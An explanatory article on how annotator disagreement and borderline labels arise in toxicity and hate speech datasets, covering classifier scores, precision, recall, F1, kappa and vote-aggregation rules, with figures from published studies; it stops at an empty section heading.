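# Ambiguous toxicity labels, borderline training examples and their effect on classifiers

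## Toxicity classifiers, their labels and their scores

A toxicity classifier is a model that decides whether a text is toxic, which roughly means rude, abusive or hateful enough that a website might want to hide it or send it to a moderator. Developers train these models on texts labelled by people, called annotators. Annotators often disagree, and most datasets keep only the most common label, so some texts are labelled "toxic" even though two in five annotators rejected that label. The question here is how a classifier changes as more of these borderline examples enter its training set. It might flag more harmless comments, miss more toxic ones, or barely change.

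### Uses of toxicity classifiers

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026). Publishers can use its score to give commenters feedback, help moderators review comments or let readers filter what they see (Perspective API, *How it Works*). Jigsaw plans to end the service on 31 December 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 papers that use or study it, so it will stay in the literature for much longer.

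Developers also use toxicity classifiers with language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some run a classifier over their training text and remove whatever it flags. Others place one between the user and the chatbot. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, notes that OpenAI's Moderation API filters hate speech for ChatGPT in this way. Models built for this second use are called guard models, and they usually check both the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply.

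### Score, threshold and loss

Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the system flags every text that scores at or above it. The decision boundary is where the output changes from not toxic to toxic.

Training determines which texts fall on which side. The model reads a labelled text and produces a score p, and a formula called the loss measures how far p lies from the label y, where y is 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. The standard choice is cross-entropy:

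loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

For a text labeled "toxic", a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset, usually several times. The formula doesn't include how sure the annotators were, so unless the developer changes something, a label chosen by three votes to two counts as much as a unanimous one.

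Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against an artificial dataset that was half toxic, so the scores match neither the severity of a comment nor the level of agreement among annotators. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of people would call the comment toxic. Researchers also haven't settled on a threshold for counting a comment as toxic. Some studies used 0.7, *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) used 0.5, and *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) found that 0.20 worked best on its data. Jigsaw also retrained the model, sometimes without announcing it. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

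### Toxic, hateful, offensive, unsafe

Papers in this field use these four words loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. They cover different things.

Perspective API defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation. This definition appears to require both conditions, but Jigsaw's annotation instructions accepted either one alone, so the model learned a broader concept than the published one.

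Hate speech is narrower than toxicity. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as abuse that targets a protected group, or a person for belonging to one. Protected characteristics include race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Calling a stranger an idiot is toxic under Jigsaw's definition but is not hate speech.

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, count any profanity as "offensive", even when it has no target, so a tweet that swears about a bad day qualifies. "Abusive" has a similar meaning but adds an element of intent, and *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) places hate speech under both terms.

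Guard models use the label "unsafe", which differs from "toxic". For example, a polite request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe but not toxic. The scheme from Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model-building team, has nine categories, including weapons instructions, leaks of personal data and copyright violations. It puts insults and hate speech in a single category with other unethical acts.

These differences affect measured error rates. Willats and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation service on the 3,728 short test sentences of HateCheck, of which 1,165 are not hateful. When they counted a flag in any harm category as a label of "hateful", the service wrongly flagged 413 of the 1,165. When they counted only its hate categories, it wrongly flagged 23. It caught every hateful sentence both times. Some of the 413 are surely not classifier errors, because HateCheck's non-hateful sentences include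 threats against individuals, which a general filter ought to flag.

Qwen's guard models show the same effect. They have a third class, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. This content counts as unsafe under a strict reading and safe under a loose one. On ToxicChat, a public benchmark of prompts, moving from the strict to the loose reading raised the largest model's F1 score (explained below, here on a scale of 100) from 68.9 to 82.8. On Aegis, another public benchmark, the same change lowered the score from 91.4 to 76.0. The makers of the two benchmarks probably set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

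Many hate speech datasets do not make clear what they count as hate speech. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 of them and found that 23 give no definition and 71 borrow one from earlier work. A finding about borderline examples in a hate speech dataset is therefore a reason to expect something similar for toxicity or safety labels, but someone would have to repeat the experiment on those labels to confirm it.

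### From five votes to one label

In an invented example, three of five annotators mark the comment "Whoever designed this junction should never be allowed near a map again" as toxic.

The majority vote rule labels the comment toxic. This single class is the comment's hard label, which enters the loss as y = 1, so the loss keeps falling as the model's score approaches 1. A soft label instead keeps the share of toxic votes, so y = 0.6 and the loss is lowest when the model outputs 0.6.

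The agreement level describes how many of the five voted the same way. This comment has weak agreement (3 to 2). A 4 to 1 vote is mild agreement and a 5 to 0 vote is unanimous, whichever side wins. Any vote that isn't unanimous is split.

The five votes are used to estimate the comment's toxic share, which is the proportion of the relevant population of annotators who would call it toxic. Nobody observes this share directly, and five votes estimate it badly. If the toxic share were 0.7, exactly three of the five votes would be "toxic" 31% of the time. If it were 0.4, so that most annotators would not call the comment toxic, the same result would still occur 23% of the time.

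Annotators often disagree about toxicity labels. HateXplain is a collection of about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal by three annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that 48.7% of the posts in HateXplain's training portion lack a unanimous label.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a classifier classifies 1,000 comments, 250 of which are labeled toxic. It flags 200 comments, and 180 of those are labeled toxic.

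| | Label: toxic | Label: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 730 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags:

precision = 180 / 200 = 0.90

recall = 180 / 250 = 0.72

The 20 false alarms lower precision and the 70 misses lower recall. Hartmann and colleagues call false alarms over-moderation and misses under-moderation. Over-moderation silences people who did nothing wrong, and under-moderation leaves users exposed to abuse.

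F1 combines the two figures in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / 1.62 = 0.80

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 comments would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25. The ordinary average of those is 0.63, but F1, their harmonic mean, is only 0.40.

Changing the threshold trades precision against recall. If the operator lowers it and the classifier now flags 300 comments, 210 of them correctly, recall rises to 0.84, precision falls to 0.70 and F1 falls to 0.76. Whether that is an improvement depends on which kind of mistake does more harm, which F1 does not measure.

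Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 0.91 in the original case (910 of 1,000). This is less impressive than it sounds, since a program that never flagged anything would reach 0.75. Accuracy becomes more misleading as toxic text becomes rarer. If 50 comments in 1,000 were toxic, the same program would reach 0.95. Zampieri and colleagues include this baseline for their test set, where calling every tweet inoffensive gives an accuracy of 0.72.

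They addressed this by using macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. The baseline that labels every tweet inoffensive has an F1 of 0.84 on inoffensive tweets and 0 on offensive ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.42. In the 1,000-comment example, F1 is 0.80 for the toxic class and 0.94 for the non-toxic class, so macro-F1 is 0.87. Two papers could therefore report 0.80 and 0.87 for the same classifier if one uses toxic-class F1 and the other uses macro-F1.

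The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a model ranks comments without fixing a threshold. The evaluator lowers the threshold from the highest score to the lowest, plots precision against recall at each step and measures the area under the curve. A perfect ranking, with every toxic comment above every harmless one, gives 1, while a random ranking gives about the proportion of toxic comments in the test set, here 0.25. The measure is useful when borderline examples may have shifted all the scores up or down, because such a shift can change F1 at a fixed threshold even if the model ranks comments as well as before.

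Precision also depends on the share of comments that are toxic. If only 50 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and the same classifier still catches 72% of them and wrongly flags 2.7% of the rest, it will flag about 36 toxic comments and 25 harmless ones. Its precision drops from 0.90 to 0.59, although the model has not changed.

### Disputed, mislabelled, or hard only for a model

When a model's classification differs from a human label, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the text may allow more than one defensible reading. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, stress that comparing a model's output with human labels cannot show which of these is the case. Their paper concerns political texts, but the same problem arises with toxicity, and much confusion about "noisy" or "ambiguous" training data comes from failing to distinguish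 the three.

The junction comment is a disputed text. Three annotators found it insulting and two found it harsh but acceptable, perhaps because they had different standards for rudeness, and none of them made a mistake. Researchers call this human label variation. Clearer instructions can reduce it, as Nakamura and colleagues found for their own material, but even the most careful instructions don't eliminate it.

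A label error is a label given for an invalid reason. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, list carelessness, misread instructions and faults in the labelling interface. An annotator who labels "Thanks, that helped a lot" as toxic has made an error, and would presumably correct it on a second look. *VariErr NLI* (2024) uses roughly this idea for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explain their labels and later check the explanations, including their own. *VariErr NLI* also acknowledges that the field has no theory or working procedure for consistently separating errors from real variation. This is even harder in toxicity datasets that publish only votes, because a 4 to 1 vote looks the same whether the fifth annotator made a mistake or disagreed.

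Some texts are easy for people to label but hard for a model. HateCheck consists of such texts almost by design. At least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the sentences that Röttger and colleagues first wrote, and they discarded the rest. Yet on sentences that negate hate, such as the statement that no member of some group deserves to die, three of the four models they tested in 2020 were right only 4% to 13% of the time. The fourth was right 96% of the time, but mainly because it hardly flagged anything. It also missed 90% of the openly dehumanising sentences.

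This kind of difficulty depends on the model, and the next model may not have it. By 2025 OpenAI's service, restricted to its hate categories, reached an F1 of 0.996 on HateCheck, although the test had been public for years and newer systems may have seen it in training. Other gaps remain. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited how models treat slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and found that the guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed example as harmful.

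The term "ambiguous" adds to the confusion because it can also describe a model's behavior during training. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) sort training examples by tracking the probability that a model gives to the recorded label after each pass through the data. They call an example "ambiguous" if that probability varies widely between passes, and "hard-to-learn" if it stays low throughout. Neither definition uses human votes. Many of the hard-to-learn examples turned out to be label errors.

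The texts that people label differently overlap with the texts that models cannot classify reliably. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models and three human coders label the same texts from 14 political science studies, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the humans. If the same is true of toxicity, a text that current models cannot classify is more likely to be one that people dispute than a text that models could not classify in 2020. This is only a tendency, however. "Borderline example" can mean either a text with a nearly even vote or a text that models cannot classify reliably, so two experiments that both add "ambiguous" data to a training set may have added quite different texts.

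## Why annotators disagree about what is toxic

Researchers classify the causes of disagreement in several ways. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, distinguish sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which focuses on online toxicity, lists differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Sandri and colleagues found that subjectivity was the main cause for offensive language. Most of the evidence below also suggests that subjectivity is the main cause, although researchers who look for errors usually find some.

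### Kappa, a measure of agreement

Two annotators who labelled comments at random would still agree fairly often. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 100 comments.

| | Ben: toxic | Ben: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: toxic | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Ana: not toxic | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

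They agree on 84 comments, so observed agreement is 0.84. Each calls 20% of the comments toxic. If their labels were independent, they would both choose "toxic" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both choose "not toxic" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa also depends on how common the toxic label is, so values from different datasets are only roughly comparable. If Ana and Ben had each called half the comments toxic and still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68.

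Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing votes. Toxicity datasets tend to score around 0.5. In *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2025), students relabeled 1,983 Wikipedia comments with an alpha of 0.57. The paper cites 0.45 and 0.51 for two earlier datasets. All three values are below 0.667, a common rule-of-thumb minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

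A low kappa doesn't show why annotators disagreed. Ana and Ben might have read every comment carefully but applied different standards, with Ana stricter about insults to politicians and Ben about swearing. Or they might share the same standards and each have flagged eight harmless comments by clicking the wrong button. Both cases would produce the same table, and therefore the same kappa, because the formula uses only the counts.

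### Missing context and sarcasm

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate passages that began with a prompt from the web and continued with text from a language model. In one passage, the speaker is tired of politicians calling the state a land of opportunity, followed by the question "Is this an idiotic statement?" Two raters chose "not toxic" and one chose "toxic". The question could be an insult or ordinary political grumbling.

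Another passage calls for a law capping the punishment for brutal rapes at 364 days in prison, then says society has done too little to protect women. Three raters called it non-toxic, three were unsure and one called it very toxic. The demand is appalling if read literally, but read as sarcasm it is a protest on behalf of the victims. Knowing who was speaking, and to whom, would probably show which reading is right, but a passage from a language model may have no real speaker or audience.

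Annotators still disagree when they can see the conversation around a comment. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) showed annotators Reddit comments in six languages within their original threads. Kappa for whether a comment might be toxic averaged only 0.42, ranging from 0.32 to 0.60 across languages. For sarcasm it averaged 0.19, even though it was calculated only on comments in which all three annotators had found a toxic implication. They did not have people label the same comments without the threads, so we can't tell how much the context helped.

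Missing context may also be a fairly minor cause. Pachinger and colleagues reread 60 comments that five annotators had labeled toxic by a vote of 3 to 2. Only four lacked context, and another five contained toxic language inside a quotation.

### Different thresholds for the same content

In 46 of those 60 comments, the label depended on the reader's judgement, usually about whether a mild jab amounts to an insult. One comment tells another Wikipedia editor to be quiet because "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous". The words describe the edits, so some readers will see criticism of the editor's work and others a personal attack. Twelve of the 60 comments had a non-human target, as this one does. Pachinger and colleagues conclude that people usually find such attacks less severe, which leaves more room for disagreement.

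People also differ in how strict they are overall. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) recruited three native speakers each of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic to label YouTube comments for sexism. The three Moroccans read the same 2,325 comments, but the most lenient labeled 33% of them sexist and the strictest 55%. The three Egyptians differed by only four percentage points. All nine annotators did well on hidden test comments with obvious answers, so inattention is an unlikely explanation, though Bazaid and Zubiaga note that obvious comments don't test how people label borderline ones.

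Muhumuza and colleagues examined which labels HateXplain's annotators disagreed over. The annotators split on 950 posts in the test set. In 405 of these (42.6%), none of them chose "normal", and they disagreed only about whether the post was "hate speech" or the less severe "offensive".

If a developer reusing the data merges "hate speech" and "offensive" into a single toxic class, the votes on all 405 posts become unanimous, and the proportion of split votes in the test portion drops from 50% to 29%. The number of borderline examples in a dataset therefore depends partly on which classes its users choose.

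HateXplain's annotators also marked the words that justified their label, which gives some evidence about whether they misread the post. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the marked words using Jaccard similarity, the number of words both annotators marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked. If one person marks four words and another marks only three of those four, the similarity is 0.75. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hate speech or offensive, 73.1% had a similarity of at least 0.3, and 58.2% were above 0.5. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

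When two annotators chose different labels for a post, the words they used to justify those labels overlapped about as much as when they chose the same label (0.59 against 0.57 on average, a difference that could easily be chance). An annotator who had misread the post would be expected to cite different words. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that the annotators saw the same evidence and applied different thresholds to it.

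This is probably right for many of the posts, but the test can miss careless reading. If a post contains one slur, an annotator who skims the post and marks the slur will overlap perfectly with a careful colleague. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three annotators per post, a 2 to 1 vote might still come from one person misreading the post.

Thresholds also differ between annotators and classifiers. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan on a five-point scale, and each comment received five ratings. All five ratings matched for only 15% of the comments, though the researchers had deliberately included many that people were likely to dispute.

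In a study by Kumar and colleagues, the median participant rating reached "moderately toxic" for only about half of the comments that Perspective API rated at least 90% likely to be toxic. A median of "slightly toxic" counted as harmless, so a lower threshold would have produced more agreement with Perspective. Some of the gap is clearly due to classifier error. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, but none of the five raters found it toxic.

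### Identity, experience and belief

The same survey measured which participants were more likely to rate comments as toxic. With the other measured traits held constant, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of giving a toxic rating, where the odds are the probability of a toxic rating divided by the probability of a non-toxic one. For example, if a participant who isn't LGBTQ+ had a 30% chance of rating a comment as toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ participant would have a chance of about 41%.

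| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important | Religion is not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not been a target | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not witnessed it | 0.78 |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have seen others abused become desensitised, while those who have been targets judge comments more strictly. Participants answered questions about these experiences after rating the comments, so the rating task may have influenced their answers. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did liberals and conservatives.

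Group membership leaves most individual variation unexplained. Kumar and colleagues used Perspective scores to predict which comments people wanted removed. Choosing a separate threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by at most 21%, while choosing one for each person improved it by 86%. The difference is large, although the 86% figure is probably inflated because each personal threshold is based on only 20 comments.

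### Reclaimed slurs

Some members of targeted groups use slurs among themselves as a sign of solidarity. A natural way to resolve disagreement about such texts is to ask people from the group. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, with 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. They used 100 online texts for each of three slurs that those communities have reclaimed. The annotators judged, among other things, whether a text used the slur in a reclaimed way and whether they would report it as hate speech.

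Annotators agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for texts with the n-word, 0.15 for the homophobic f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Telling annotators to assume that the author belonged to the group the word targets made almost no difference. Alpha for the decision to report was 0.18 under that assumption and 0.15 when they assumed an outsider had written the text. In interviews, annotators traced their judgements to personal history, such as how their families had used the word.

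The sample was small, and Chance and colleagues didn't train the annotators, who may have disagreed partly because they understood the questions differently. The study included no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show whether members of a group judge these texts better than other people do, but it does show that people who share an identity can still disagree about them.

### Guidelines that ask for an opinion and guidelines that set a rule

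Annotators rely on their own opinions when the instructions don't cover a case. The raters in the study by Welbl and colleagues had definitions of toxicity and worked examples, but the definitions did not make clear whether to count rudeness towards Nazis, discriminatory political opinions, neutral reports about war, or an educational article about sex as toxic.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that dataset creators should decide in advance whether they want annotators' own opinions. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, so the dataset works like an opinion survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, they all apply one rule, whether or not they like it. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how beliefs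 about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

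Agreement was 73.9%, but the kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. The short definition did not improve agreement, and the people who received it disagreed about much the same tweets as the people who gave their own view. A dataset whose annotators saw only a sentence or two of definition therefore probably contains personal opinions, whatever its creators intended.

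Detailed guidelines don't always prevent disagreement. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites earlier research that found low agreement on German hate speech despite detailed guidelines. Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic guidelines describe eight types of sexism and five types of comment that mention women without being sexist, with examples of each. Their annotators still disagreed on 34% of the comments, and kappa was 0.53. Röttger and colleagues accept that no set of rules can cover every case, and that annotators may keep their biases even where a rule exists.

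The type of guideline also affects how to interpret a split vote. Under prescriptive guidelines, a split means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and the dataset's creators can fix both. Under descriptive guidelines, a split may reflect a real difference of opinion, and there is no official answer to check it against. Röttger and colleagues point out that kappa then measures at best how subjective the task is, and is a poor measure of how well the annotators worked. They think most datasets of the time did not clearly choose either approach, so users have to guess what the splits mean.

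### Carelessness and other errors

Dataset creators can test annotators for carelessness. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 comments with clear answers among the others, and annotators labelled 98.3% of these 450 correctly on average. They also showed annotators 96 comments twice, and annotators repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time on average.

The second figure allows a rough estimate of how many splits come from inconsistency alone. If each label had a 3.4% chance of being a random slip, annotators would contradict themselves 6.6% of the time. Three annotators with identical standards and this slip rate would split on about 10% of comments, compared with the actual 34%. The estimate is crude because it assumes that slips are equally likely on every comment, but it suggests that inconsistency explains only a minority of the splits.

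Errors matter more when the vote is close. Pachinger and colleagues judged seven of their 60 comments with 3 to 2 votes to be definitely toxic and four to be definitely not toxic. If they were right about those four, a majority vote would have put four false "toxic" labels into the training set.

Schouten and colleagues asked three annotators to review their own disagreements on 47 of the 499 English comments in ToxiREX. The annotators corrected their mistakes and sorted each remaining difference by cause. The differences concerned eight questions about what a comment implied, such as whom it targeted and whether it described the target's behaviour or nature.

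| Category | Meaning | Share of comments, lowest to highest across the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error | At least one annotator made a mistake | 2% to 21% |
| Orthogonal | The answers differ but are all correct | 0% to 34% |
| Subjective | The annotators read the comment differently and accept each other's readings as valid | 0% to 19% |
| Disjunct | No other category fits, usually because an annotator rejects another's reading | 0% to 9% |
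| Conditional | The difference follows automatically from an earlier one | Not in the percentages; 0 to 25 of the 47 comments |

These figures leave out a few differences with more than one cause. In an orthogonal case, one annotator recorded that a comment accused the Belgian police of behaving badly, another that it accused them of behaving badly compared with protesters, and both were right. In a subjective case, a comment mocked Israel for dishonesty, and the annotators differed on whether it targeted only the state or its supporters too. In a disjunct case, a comment proposed locking up Antifa and the Proud Boys, a far-right group, in the same cell to fight it out. One annotator thought it wished harm on Antifa, another that it wished harm on both groups, and the third that it predicted bad behaviour from both. In a conditional case, annotators disagree about whether a comment compares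 its target with anyone, so they can't agree on who the other party is.

Before the review, the annotators had given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. Once Schouten and colleagues allowed for errors and orthogonal answers, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from mistakes or from different but compatible answers. However, the review included only comments on which the annotators already agreed about toxicity. It shows how people differ over the meaning of a toxic comment, but the proportions could be quite different for votes on whether a comment is toxic.

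### Noise or information

Researchers long treated disagreement as noise. They assumed that each text has a correct label that annotators sometimes miss, so they looked for unreliable annotators, collected more labels for difficult texts or took a majority vote. One good reason to work this way is that a website has to either show a comment or hide it, and users deserve the same rule whichever moderator is on duty. Röttger and colleagues add that a written rule is easier to criticize than a mixture of unstated opinions. Pachinger and colleagues also found real annotation errors, and a training method that treats every vote as a considered view will learn those errors.

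The opposing view is that disagreement contains information about the text and its readers. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite research on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. If the disagreement were only noise, extra ratings should have produced a clear majority for one answer. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), which introduced an offensive language dataset with five votes per text, found that classifiers could still learn from examples with low agreement, and that the labels on these examples did not look random.

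A majority vote can also repeatedly override the judgments of the same people. LGBTQ+ people made up 16% of the participants in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. If five participants were drawn at random to judge each comment, LGBTQ+ people would be the majority on only about 3% of panels, even for comments about them.

Whether to correct a dissenting vote or keep it depends partly on the dataset's purpose. A company enforcing a written policy has reason to correct it, while a researcher surveying opinions has reason to keep it. The choice also depends on how many split votes are mistakes. For toxicity labels collected without a detailed rulebook, the evidence suggests that mistakes account for a minority of split votes, though too many to ignore.

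More votes per text would help to separate the two. If 100 people rated "Thanks, that helped a lot", a few careless clicks would hardly matter, whereas the comment about the road junction might stay close to 60 to 40. Collecting that many votes is expensive, though. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

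## How split votes become borderline training examples

Most dataset creators collect only a few votes per text and combine them using a rule. A text with a split vote may be labeled toxic, labeled not toxic, or left out of the training set, depending on the rule and on who happened to vote.

### Rules for combining votes

Wang and colleagues recorded how the creators of 135 hate speech datasets handled disagreement. The last column below shows how each approach would treat the road junction comment, which three of five annotators called toxic.

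| Approach | Datasets | Result for the junction comment |
|---|---|---|
| Take the majority vote | 48 | Toxic |
| Ask annotators from outside the original pool | 27 | Depends on the newcomers |
| Discuss the text in a meeting | 8 | Depends on the discussion |
| Discard texts with disagreement | 9 | Not in the dataset |

Some dataset creators use a cut-off other than half. The junction comment is toxic if the cut-off is two votes out of five, but not if it is four. Others break ties in favour of the toxic label. Ties can easily occur because projects that draw annotators from a larger pool mostly assign only two to each text. This may be why so many creators bring in an outsider to settle them.

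*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) argues that majority vote suits a dataset whose labels must follow a written rule. Wang and colleagues object that voting doesn't examine why annotators disagreed. They prefer meetings, where annotators can presumably find out whether one of them misread the text.

Discarding posts with split votes changes the balance of labels in a dataset. In HateXplain's test portion, Muhumuza and colleagues found split votes on 67.9% of the posts labelled "offensive", 50.5% of those labelled "hate speech" and 35.5% of those labelled "normal". Removing all of these posts would reduce the share of "offensive" posts from 28% to 18%. The classifier would be trained on fewer hard cases and fewer offensive posts of any kind.

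### How often a small panel gets it wrong

Suppose 60% of the relevant population would call a text toxic, so its toxic share is 0.6. If three people drawn at random vote independently, the majority says "toxic" when all three do or when exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With five people, it takes five, four or three toxic votes:

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.078 + 0.259 + 0.346 = 0.683

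Most people would therefore reject the label that such texts get in 35% of cases with three votes and 32% with five. Small panels do much better on texts about which people mostly agree. The table shows the chance that a panel's majority contradicts the population's.

| Toxic share | 3 votes | 5 votes | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 21.6% | 16.3% | 5.0% |
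| 0.6 | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% |
| 0.55 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 34.7% |

*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) cites earlier recommendations of at least 12 to 15 annotators per text. If 80% of potential annotators would call a text toxic, the majority of a panel that size would almost never be wrong, but at 60% it would still be wrong a fifth of the time.

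Small panels also give conflicting labels to texts that are nearly the same. If two comments differ only in which road junction they complain about, and each has a toxic share of 0.6 and gets five votes, they will receive opposite labels 43% of the time (2 × 0.683 × 0.317). If both had a toxic share of 0.9, they would receive opposite labels less than 2% of the time.

Narrow votes for "toxic" are probably less reliable than narrow votes for "not toxic", because most collections contain far more harmless text. Suppose 40% of people would call each of 2,000 comments toxic, and 60% would call each of another 1,000 toxic. Five-person panels would vote 3 to 2 for "toxic" on about 461 comments in the first group and 346 in the second. So 57% of the narrow toxic labels would be on comments that most people don't consider toxic, while only 25% of the narrow non-toxic labels would be on comments that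 most people do consider toxic.

These labels are not necessarily errors. Every annotator may have read the text carefully and voted as they meant to, but the panel was too small to represent everyone else.

The arithmetic assumes that each panel is a fresh random draw, which is not quite true of real datasets. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) found that one annotator voted on 5,730 posts in HateXplain, or 28% of the dataset. If that person is stricter than most, the labels on thousands of posts lean the same way, and collecting more posts from the same annotators won't average out the bias.

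### Unequal numbers of votes

Jigsaw's public dataset of about 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments platform gives the proportion of annotators who called each comment toxic. Its users usually count 0.5 or more as toxic. The proportions keep more information than a majority vote would, but some are more reliable than others because the number of annotators varies. Arhin and colleagues found that some comments had 3 annotators and one had 4,936.

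In one example, a comment that one of three annotators calls toxic gets a score of 0.33, while a comment that 100 of 1,000 annotators call toxic gets 0.10. The first comment appears over three times as toxic. But even if only 10% of all possible annotators would call it toxic, a random three would include exactly one toxic vote 24% of the time.

The number of votes is also related to the label. The percentages below come from the counts that Arhin and colleagues published and exclude the smallest groups and comments with more than 100 annotators.

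| Annotators per comment | Comments | Toxic (0.5 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,185,412 | 0.3% |
| 5 to 10 | 542,226 | 11.4% |
| 21 to 50 | 5,874 | 41.8% |
| 51 to 75 | 54,084 | 72.4% |
| 76 to 100 | 14,561 | 85.1% |

To estimate disagreement reliably, Villate-Castillo and colleagues kept only comments with at least ten annotators. This raised the proportion of toxic comments in their data from 7.93% to 38.52%. The comments with the best-measured toxic share are therefore not typical, probably because Jigsaw collected more votes on comments that already looked toxic. If a researcher compared the disputed comments in such a subset with clear comments from the full dataset, any difference between the resulting classifiers could come from how the comments were selected.

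Extra votes also make unanimity rarer. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* relabelled 100 HateXplain posts, with its five authors as the annotators. With two annotators, 81% of the labels were unanimous, and with all five, only 56% were. Unanimity falls as annotators are added even if opinion on the posts stays the same. If nine in ten people would give each post the same label, two annotators would agree on 82% of the posts and five would agree on 59%. A unanimous vote of three, as in HateXplain, is therefore weaker evidence of a clear case than a unanimous vote of five.

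### Moving the threshold

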